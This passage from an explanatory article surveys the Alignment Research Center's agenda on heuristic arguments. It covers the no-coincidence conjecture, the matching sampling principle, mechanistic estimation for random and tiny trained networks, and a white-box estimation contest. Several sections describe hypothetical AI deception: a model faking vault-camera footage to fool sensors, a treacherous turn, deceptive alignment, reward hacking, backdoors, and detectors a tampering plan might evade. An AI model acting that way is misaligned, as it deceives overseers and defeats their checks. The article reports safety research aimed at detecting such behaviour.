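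Both conditions are awkward to use because they involve the estimator's predictions of its own output. A program could satisfy the first by detecting questions about its future estimates and repeating its current one. Also, researchers who are still looking for an estimator can't learn much from a rule about how it handles its own code.

So Christiano and colleagues tried a condition they could check from outside, called accuracy. It requires errors to average to zero over some known range of problems, and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictions over that range. They had problems with this condition in both cases they studied. In one, they wanted to combine simple estimates of the average product of several random quantities. They proved that finding the exact weights is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.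 Approximate weights are easier to find, but their method can be very slow when two estimates are nearly the same.

The other case was the permanent of a square table of numbers. You compute it by choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for all possible choices. The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. Statistical regression finds the best weighted combination of these, which is accurate in the required sense. But this combination can be negative even when every number in the table is positive. For a two-by-two table with 4 in one corner and 0.1 everywhere else, the permanent is 0.41 and the regression estimate is about −0.99. Another natural way to combine the three estimates avoids negative answers for positive tables but isn't accurate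 in the required sense.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right condition, and left open whether a better version of the principle exists. Most of this work dated from 2023, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*. After two papers, ARC had a clearer account of what a heuristic estimator should do, but it still had no general-purpose estimator.

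### Must there always be a reason?

Even a perfect estimator would be little use to ARC if trained networks worked for no reason that anyone could write down. ARC is confident that such reasons exist because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

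The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 seem to stay ahead of those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to find a heuristic explanation. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments. Another reason for caution is that a conjecture rarely becomes famous unless somebody has a reason to believe it.

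Not every unlikely event needs an explanation. Hilton gives the example of an event that should happen 1% of the time and takes 10 bits to describe. There are about a thousand descriptions of that length, so about ten such events should happen by chance. The principle applies when far more of them happen than would be expected by chance.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a version of the no-coincidence principle precise enough to be true or false. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) sets out ARC's conjecture, first formulated in 2023, about reversible circuits. These circuits turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output.

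The strings have 3*n* bits, and the outrageous coincidence is that no input whose last *n* bits are zeros gives an output whose last *n* bits are also zeros. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros. A circuit that scrambled its inputs at random would give each of them a roughly 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in 10 zeros. About a thousand would do so on average, and the chance that none would is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. For general *n* the chance is about e^(−2ⁿ).

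Some circuits nevertheless have the property. One that flips every bit does, because it turns final zeros into ones, and anybody who looks at the wiring can see why. The conjecture says that there is always something of this sort to find. More exactly, it says that some fast program *V*, given a circuit and a string of advice, does both of the following:

- For every circuit with the property, there is advice of reasonable length that makes *V* accept.
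- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

("Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit.)

*V* could easily meet either condition alone, by accepting every circuit or rejecting every circuit. To meet both, it has to detect something that circuits with the property share and random circuits almost always lack.

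The 99% figure makes the conjecture weaker than a claim about proofs. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every circuit with the property has a short proof of it. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. With 99%, *V* may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest has roughly a 37% chance of having the property by luck. *V* must accept all the circuits of this kind that have it, and may have no way to tell them from the others.

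One of ARC's earlier versions of this conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. A program could check that well enough by trying a few random inputs, without any advice or explanation. Sampling doesn't help with the current version, because when *n* is large a program would have to try an enormous number of inputs before finding one that breaks the pattern.

ARC sees a trained network as similar to a circuit with the strange property. The network makes far fewer errors on its training data than one with random weights would, so something in its structure should account for this, and the advice string stands for that account. ARC wrote that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and look for a new research direction. But the conjecture could be true without helping ARC much. It would guarantee only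 that suitable advice exists, and ARC would still have to find it. The advice also wouldn't have to resemble an explanation, as long as *V* accepts it in the right cases.

The evidence so far is modest. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but large ones may be different. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This makes it easier to challenge, since refuting a stronger version would mean that the conjecture or the assumption is false. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out pure luck, but it thinks people might still find a particular *V* that seems to work. In 2026, Winer still treated the broader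 principle as a belief that guides ARC's work, and wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to find structure and use it.

### Noticing when the reason changes

ARC could apply a good heuristic estimator to the vault problem. Researchers would first collect cases where they trust what happened, and find an argument that explains why the model does well on them. When a new plan also produced a good-looking forecast, they would check whether the same argument explained that forecast. If not, they would reject the plan or investigate. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and Mark Xu discussed it at length in an interview with Filan (2023). One hope was to catch a treacherous turn, when an AI that has behaved well begins to act against people.

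Suppose the predictor forecasts the readings of a camera, a scale and a laser, and each sensor reports a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, all three would report a diamond in an eighth of those cases. But they always agree, so all three report one in half of them. A heuristic argument can explain this agreement by identifying a part of the predictor's calculations that feeds into all three forecasts. In the trusted cases, that part tracks whether the diamond is there.

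Now the AI proposes a plan that would fool each sensor separately. All three forecasts still show a diamond, but this time the shared part doesn't produce that result. According to the argument, their agreement is again a coincidence, so a detector could raise an alarm.

The main attraction for ELK is that nobody has to know that the shared part represents a diamond. The explanation can be in terms that mean nothing to people, as long as a computer can check it. It wouldn't need the translation between human and machine concepts that so many proposals for training a reporter failed to achieve. But an alarm is less useful than a truthful reporter, because it would show that something unusual was behind the forecast but not what had happened to the diamond.

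It is hard to say when two forecasts have the same reason, because no two plans are exactly alike inside the network. A new lock that keeps the diamond safe is also unusual, and a detector that flagged everything new would make the AI useless. But an explanation broad enough to cover every way of keeping the diamond safe may also cover some ways of faking the footage.

The explanation also has to be a good one. A list of every training case and its result would account for the model's success completely, and would be no help with a new case. Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a better explanation makes the fact less surprising without being very long itself. As a rough measure of quality they gave

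log(estimated probability of the fact, given the argument) − length of the argument.

The list fails by this measure because it is as long as the data it explains. They considered the exact formula unreasonable because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others of the same length. They offered it only to indicate what a proper definition might look like.

Mallen and colleagues had built a similar detector for their quirky models, but it learned what was normal from the model's activations on ordinary questions, without using an explanation of why the model answered them correctly. A tampering plan designed to keep the activations looking ordinary might get past it. ARC hoped that a detector based on an explanation would be harder to evade.

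The Alignment Research Center still describes its work as trying to formalize explanations so that people can tell when a new input may lead to anomalous behavior. Winer thinks that this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, would, if it worked, solve both deceptive alignment (when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals) and reward hacking (when it earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure). But he writes that nobody has turned the idea into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

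By 2026 ARC had mostly set this work aside, and Winer listed it as an optional part of the agenda. ARC was concentrating on why models do well in training, which it would need to understand before it could build such a detector.

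## What theorems and experiments has the heuristic-arguments agenda produced?

ARC still had no general-purpose estimator in 2024, but that year it published two papers on narrower questions.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compares two ways to estimate the chance that a language model will produce an output too rare to turn up in random samples. With a good estimate, developers could train against a dangerous behavior before anyone had seen it. Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate to account for favoring those inputs. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives its possible outputs, and uses the far end of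 that distribution to estimate how often the rare output would score highest. Importance sampling did better, though both methods beat plain random sampling, as Hilton also reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. The success of importance sampling was awkward for ARC because the method depends on finding inputs that cause the failure.

The other paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, is about a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one secret input, the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. A defender then receives an input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The Alignment Research Center was interested partly because a deceptively aligned model would also behave well until a particular situation arose. Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues proved that if the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger,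 a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defense exists for circuits in general.

Outsiders had less success with mechanistic anomaly detection. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI built detectors that traced how a language model's internal parts contributed to its answers, but none consistently did better than simpler detectors that used only activations. EleutherAI's detectors were not based on a heuristic argument, because nobody could produce one for a language model, so ARC's version of the idea remains untested.

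### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a goal it could measure, which was to estimate what a network does more accurately than random sampling can.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* motivates this work with a simple safety plan. Developers build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They search for situations where catastrophic outputs are most likely and train the model not to produce them. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, a problem ARC hoped to address separately. But even with a perfect detector, developers would need to estimate how often catastrophes occur, and random sampling is far too slow if they are rare.

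Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, so developers would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to see one. If they understood the model well enough to know that the conditions were independent, they could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

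Three million samples is on the low side. A million samples have only a 63% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event, and a precise estimate might take a hundred times as many, though that is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. Wrongly assuming that the three conditions are independent is a bigger danger. If one hidden fault caused all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

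ARC turned its goal into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle (MSP). Averaging a network's outputs on *N* random inputs gives an estimate of its mean output, with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well in about the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the network's list of weights.

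As stated, this is too easy, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore makes part of the input a randomly chosen context and requires the estimator to predict the average output for that context. Its errors have to be small on average over all the contexts, and a short explanation can't list that many answers.

A good explanation is also useful only if someone can find it. In a stronger version of the conjecture, a program builds the explanation while tracking the network's training, and takes about as long as the training does. That would roughly double the compute needed for training, an alignment tax that ARC considers small.

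ARC's main reason for believing the MSP is the no-coincidence principle. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation could describe. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, so there are just 1,024 cases, and 49% of them happen to give 1. The explanation would then be that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator could check all 1,024 cases itself.

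With time for just 512 checks, the estimator would do only somewhat better than sampling. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes to do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

Nobody can strictly prove or refute the MSP yet, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer says the rule against trusting samples covers the parts of a network as well as the whole. For example, a mechanistic estimator can't treat two neurons as correlated in general just because they rise and fall together on 100 samples.

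### A billion signs

Winer illustrates the rule with the Liouville function, which equals +1 for a positive integer with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, which has three factors, so its value is −1. The task is to estimate the function's average over the positive integers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

Suppose someone checks a million of these numbers at random and finds that 500,500 are +1 and 499,500 are −1. The values add up to 1,000, so their average is 0.001. A sampling estimate uses 0.001 as the average for all the numbers, assuming the rest are similar.

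A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that the two values are equally common and that the value for one number doesn't help predict the value for another. It counts the value for every unchecked number as zero, so it divides the same total by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.000001. The estimator can pick the numbers it checks at random, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

If the presumption is right, the mechanistic estimate is much better, because an average of a billion random signs is typically only 0.00003 away from zero, while an average of a million is typically about 0.001 away. If the presumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be badly off, while the sampling estimate would still be off by only about 0.001. ARC holds that someone could then find an argument that corrects the mechanistic estimate.

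Mathematicians proved long ago that the Liouville function's two values are equally common in the long run. While the Riemann hypothesis was still open, Winer wrote that independence was unproved but would follow from it. An AI-assisted proof came in November 2026. The hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the function's running total, which can grow hardly faster than the square root of the number of terms. A sum of random signs grows at about the same rate, so the proof supports the estimate near zero. It doesn't establish independence in every sense. A separate conjecture covers whether the values of neighboring numbers are related.

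### Random networks

ARC began with problems that had no learned structure. One was to estimate the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every direction in a random set. Taking the directions in the set one at a time, ARC's algorithm makes an exact update to its running result, then replaces that result with a simpler approximation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same method to a wider family of problems, including the permanents of random matrices.

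The main result so far is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate the average for that network, rather than the average over all such networks, which is zero by symmetry.

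Wu and colleagues' algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. It tracks statistics of each layer, up to some maximum order *K*, without running the network on any input. In a wide network, the covariance of two different neurons is small, so approximating it roughly adds little error. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, and neither does the error from approximating it. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated terms in which a neuron appears more than once more carefully, and when *K* was odd they also tracked one extra number summarizing the next order. When they removed these two refinements, the error stopped falling with width.

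Let *n* be the number of neurons in each layer and ε² the acceptable squared error. For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of their algorithm takes no longer than this, up to a constant factor. A version that stores the statistics in compressed form takes time proportional to only *n*/ε², provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*². For any fixed depth, this compressed version must therefore beat sampling once the network is wide enough.

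The theorems don't specify how wide that is, because the constant factor depends on the depth. They also hold only on average over random weights, and only for polynomial activation functions. The experiments mostly used ReLU, a common non-polynomial activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to cover ReLU.

The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. In wide networks, the squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, as the theory predicts, so with *K* = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight. In narrow networks, tracking more statistics sometimes made the estimates worse.

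At width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the algorithms were often slower than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimize the software described in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

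The result most relevant to safety is about estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of networks with 4 hidden layers so that the average output became the probability of crossing a high threshold. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples would. That many samples can't give a useful estimate of a probability much below 1 in 5,695, and guessing zero would be more accurate. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

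Wu and colleagues also used the algorithm for training. They took a random network of width 16 and trained another of width 8 to imitate it, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce an estimated error instead of one measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training makes the weights less random.

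Other researchers had already passed means and covariances through networks, and Fischer and colleagues had trained small image classifiers this way in 2022. The new parts are the extension to higher orders and the proof that the errors shrink as networks widen.

Random networks may also help with ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which needs a standard for what would happen by chance. Dunbar (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed wide random networks whose activation functions average to zero as this standard. Their outputs are nearly independent, so a striking pattern among them would call for an explanation.

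### The white-box challenge

ARC's algorithm performs poorly at greater depth, and in May 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on it. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed entrants to use any method, including sampling, and unlimited help from language models, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

Each entry was a program that received a random network's weights and estimated the average output of every neuron. AIcrowd, the contest platform that ran the challenge with ARC, scored the final-layer estimates by squared error and rewarded programs that used less computation than the rules allowed. If a program exceeded the computation limit on a network, AIcrowd replaced its estimates for that network with zeros. In both prize rounds, the limit was high enough to run the network about 65,000 times, counting one multiplication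 and one addition per weight.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | None |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

The ratio in the fourth column matters because Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's relative error is at most a constant times (layers ÷ width)ᴷ. With *K* = 3, this bound is 64 times higher for Phase 1 than for the warm-up, and 512 times higher than for Phase 2.

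AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) presented the extra depth as more structure for entrants to recover. In the warm-up, the leading entries had apparently combined ARC's third-order method with small trained networks, but in Phase 1 the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

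In Phase 1, people trying hard to win money on deep random networks mostly did better with sampling. This doesn't refute the MSP, since a better mechanistic method may exist that nobody found in six weeks. A mechanistic winner in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence in ARC's favor than one in Phase 1, because the organizers had moved back to the kind of network where ARC's method was already known to work well. The Phase 2 networks have 16 layers and a width of 1,024, which is the same ratio of depth to width as in the networks with 4 layers and a width of 256 on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling.

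*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled with the help of a language model, gives more detail about what went wrong. One entrant found that the benefit of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. In methods that track only means and covariances, each layer added a small error to the mean, which later layers carried forward uncorrected.

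The better published entries chose their test inputs more cleverly. Two teams independently chose the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Mechanistic estimates still helped correct sampling errors. One entrant predicted the average activations at the sixth layer from the weights, compared them with the sampled averages, and used the difference to adjust the final estimate. This cut the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

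The best scores are harder to interpret. The leaders' errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entry, and none of the leaders had explained their methods. Some entries may have fitted the particular networks on the public leaderboard. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry whose compute use varied across the 50 public networks but was identical on all 50 private ones.

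ARC also set aside $30,000 across the two phases for the most useful algorithmic ideas. For this award, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favored mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. An entry could win the main prize on accuracy without teaching ARC much. The Phase 2 winners were due to be announced on 15 November.

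### Tiny networks that have learned something

Random networks haven't learned anything, so ARC also studies a collection of trained networks, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of the work described in ARC's *AlgZoo* concerns recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons by the same rule at each step.

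For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. If the network selects one of ten positions, 10% is already a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

The best-understood example is a 10-parameter network that takes two numbers and picks the second-largest, which is just the smaller one. ARC treated the inputs, *x*₀ and *x*₁, as a point on a plane and divided the plane into six regions, within each of which the network follows a simple linear rule. In four regions it is always right. In the other two it effectively compares *a*₀*x*₀ with *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so it can go wrong only when the two inputs are almost equal. These errors take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. Estimating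 the error rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also applied a stricter test called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how unlikely the facts used in the explanation are and how much surprise the explanation leaves. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The total for the 10-parameter network was about 40 bits, including 22 for the near-equality of *a*₀ and *a*₁ in the two regions. ARC thought this plausibly met the standard.

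The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every region becomes impractical. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid much of the checking. This method roughly matched sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

ARC could not fully explain a network with only 432 parameters. The network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out that one neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. A second neuron stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Other neurons track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right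 99% of the time.

But knowing how to solve the task doesn't explain why the trained network succeeds 95.3% of the time. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and it had no way to account for the errors in its approximations. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and it has published the problem as an open challenge.

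In a 2026 discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC told a reader more bluntly, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". Researchers did analyze the 10-parameter network, but by hand, and ARC wants an algorithm that would also work on much larger networks.

The reader replied that they had already solved the 432-parameter network, and posted a summary written by an AI model. The summary gave an accuracy of 0.953019, calculated from the weights and identical to the sampled accuracy. The code was private, so other readers couldn't check it. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because a sampled accuracy nearly always contains some random error, which an estimate made without those samples would be unlikely to reproduce.

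### From random weights to language models

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator each time training changes the weights.

Extending the Alignment Research Center's present method to trained networks is hard because the method relies on the activations of a wide random network being close to normally distributed. In such a network, the largest departures from a normal distribution are the low-order ones, which the algorithm tracks. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and there are too many of these to track them all. ARC hopes that an explanation updated throughout training could show which ones matter.

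ARC has partly solved an intermediate case, in which a network has a single, very wide hidden layer and training changes only the weights out of that layer, leaving the weights into it random. Even in this case, the low-order statistics may not be the largest, so ARC represents the network as a polynomial whose coefficients come from the explanation. A program could learn these coefficients alongside the weights. The network's average output is then an infinite sum built from the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time available. For layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking for an efficient method in 2025.

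Recurrent networks add another difficulty because they apply the same weights at every step. This allows much more complicated structure to arise than in a random MLP, which has fresh weights in every layer. ARC expected even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. The second-largest-number networks present both difficulties because they are recurrent and trained.

Language models also receive inputs that nobody can describe with a formula. The inputs in ARC's experiments come from a normal distribution, while a chatbot's come from its users, and deduction alone can't establish how often they make each kind of request. Winer would allow an estimator to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as it analyzes the model mechanistically. He argues that training has heavily optimized the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized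 the world that way.

In the simplest case, the inputs are normally distributed with known variance and unknown mean. An estimator can use *T* samples to infer the mean, then calculate the model's average output for that distribution. Its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, like the error from running the model on all *T* samples, but is smaller by a constant factor. ARC had spent very little time on real data by 2026, although Winer thought the subject had become a series of definite technical questions.

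But better-defined inputs wouldn't be enough. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano imagines generating simple mathematics problems at random and giving them to GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI. The distribution of problems is clear and anyone can measure how often the model answers correctly, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing the model's weights.

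## Can explanations of trained networks be found, and would they be enough?

Christiano thinks people could in principle explain GPT-5.6 well enough to predict its mathematics score without running it. A model with trillions of parameters is far bigger than anything mathematicians have analyzed, but he sees no fundamental difference between it and the systems they already understand. ARC's plan is to find an explanation of why a model does well in training, use it to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and train the model to improve the predicted behavior.

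In ordinary training, developers score a model only in situations they can produce. Christiano wants the score to also reflect what the model would do in situations nobody can set up in a laboratory.

### Two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two big bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, a broad form of the no-coincidence principle. For example, billiard balls in a simulation might gather on one side of the table, or an algorithm expected to solve 1% of random logic puzzles might solve 99%. Christiano says people have eventually understood essentially every such surprise well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. He thinks this bet is very likely right.

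David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, was less sure. The possible counterexample that worried him most was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple reason for it. ARC therefore had to suppose that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed the reason.

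The riskier bet is that explaining a pattern is not much harder than finding it. Christiano takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, because mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. But Chebyshev noticed his pattern in the primes decades before anyone could explain it. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns than mathematicians find by hand. Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too, if people set up the search properly, but he puts the chance at less than even. ARC still can't explain its own 432-parameter network.

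One reader of Christiano's post said this sounded like a bet on P = NP, the widely doubted idea that problems with easily checked solutions are always easy to solve. Someone replied that ARC's bet might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. ARC needs a search for explanations to keep up with the training that produced the network, which is itself a search. It doesn't need every easily checked explanation to be easy to find.

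Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, do the same for models trained on real-world data, and use the results to answer questions that sampling can't. Counting some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If reaching the ambitious goals halved the risk, ARC's work would have to raise the chance of reaching them by four percentage points to produce that cut without the smaller benefits.

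Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months, because the plan is now specific enough to be proven wrong.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave them about zero. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but he wrote that the stakes were so high that any larger number would have obliged him to go back to work at ARC. This is a reason to distrust his exact figure, but his objections don't depend on the number.

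### Facts that a network can only learn

Matolcsi set out his objections in three posts in 2025, after leaving ARC. ARC recommended them to readers in a short notice, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York. He also admitted that he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, so they may have had answers he didn't know about.

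He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. After "Barack", a language model predicts "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, which no one could derive from the weights. The model learned only that one word often follows the other, and an explanation of its behavior has to take that as given. But if people can take some facts as given, they could also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which would make the explanation useless for safety.

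An ARC researcher first replied that a theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would be valuable even if it left this problem aside. After more thought, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, after returning to ARC. In 2025 ARC had expected to take some facts even about pure computation as given, such as the rule of thumb in chess that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain all such facts. For example, an estimator should be able to work out that a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. Only facts about data from an unknown source may go unexplained.

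Christiano wants the explanation to rely on the simplest of those facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model. The fact that a particular model always behaves well is far more complicated, about as complicated as the model itself. For it to be a plain fact about the world, the world would have to produce inputs that depend on how the model would respond to them. No sensible learning method would adopt that hypothesis, so the explanation would have to show what in the model causes the good behavior.

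Matolcsi also asked how a computer would choose between competing explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't connected the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. But a search that rewards such connections might use all its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the part of the network responsible for deception.

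One commenter thought that training suggested a solution. Gradient descent already settles which facts a model should memorize and which it should derive from something more general, without anyone specifying how, and a good score for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi disagreed, answering that training favors whatever makes the model perform well. An explanation, he said, must cover the model's scheming even if that adds nothing to performance, while ignoring countless other facts that also add nothing.

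Christiano's later answer removes most of the choice. ARC used to imagine an argument written for one particular question. It now imagines a single explanation that a computer can use for any typical question about the network. The explanation covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator works out the details that have no structure behind them, and can do so more accurately with more computing time. A very specific question may need a little extra advice, in proportion to its length.

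This is clearer than the 2025 plan, but it also requires more. Christiano acknowledges that it makes the agenda look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier steps. It gives no reassurance to someone who doubts that a computer can find a complete explanation. Matolcsi had said he would change his mind if one method could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. ARC doesn't have such a method yet.

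Another difficulty is that much of what an AI does depends on things outside it. If it solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that Python works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation has to include something about them. ARC told Matolcsi that an explanation only needs to contain as much knowledge as the model does, but he never understood how to make that precise.

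Christiano now proposes having a computer learn a separate set of facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives accurate results. The computer would learn whatever it needs to predict how well the AI does on its tasks. Since the AI also learned from how well it did, Christiano expects these facts to include everything the AI could have learned about its surroundings. He admits that the computer would still have to choose which facts to learn. Winer lists real-world data among the unfinished parts of the plan. Christiano thinks ARC could test his proposal fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

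Some things outside an AI have goals of their own. People expect to find food in a shop because competent employees are paid to put it there, though few could explain in more detail how it arrives. But if a computer's explanation is only that the cameras will show a diamond because a capable AI wants them to, it fits honest guarding and faked footage equally well. Matolcsi pointed out that the same problem arises when the AI builds another AI to guard the vault. Christiano agreed, and said ARC could not guarantee that an aligned AI would succeed in aligning its successors. ARC would try to give that AI good methods, as it tries to do for human researchers.

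### Would an explanation reveal the danger?

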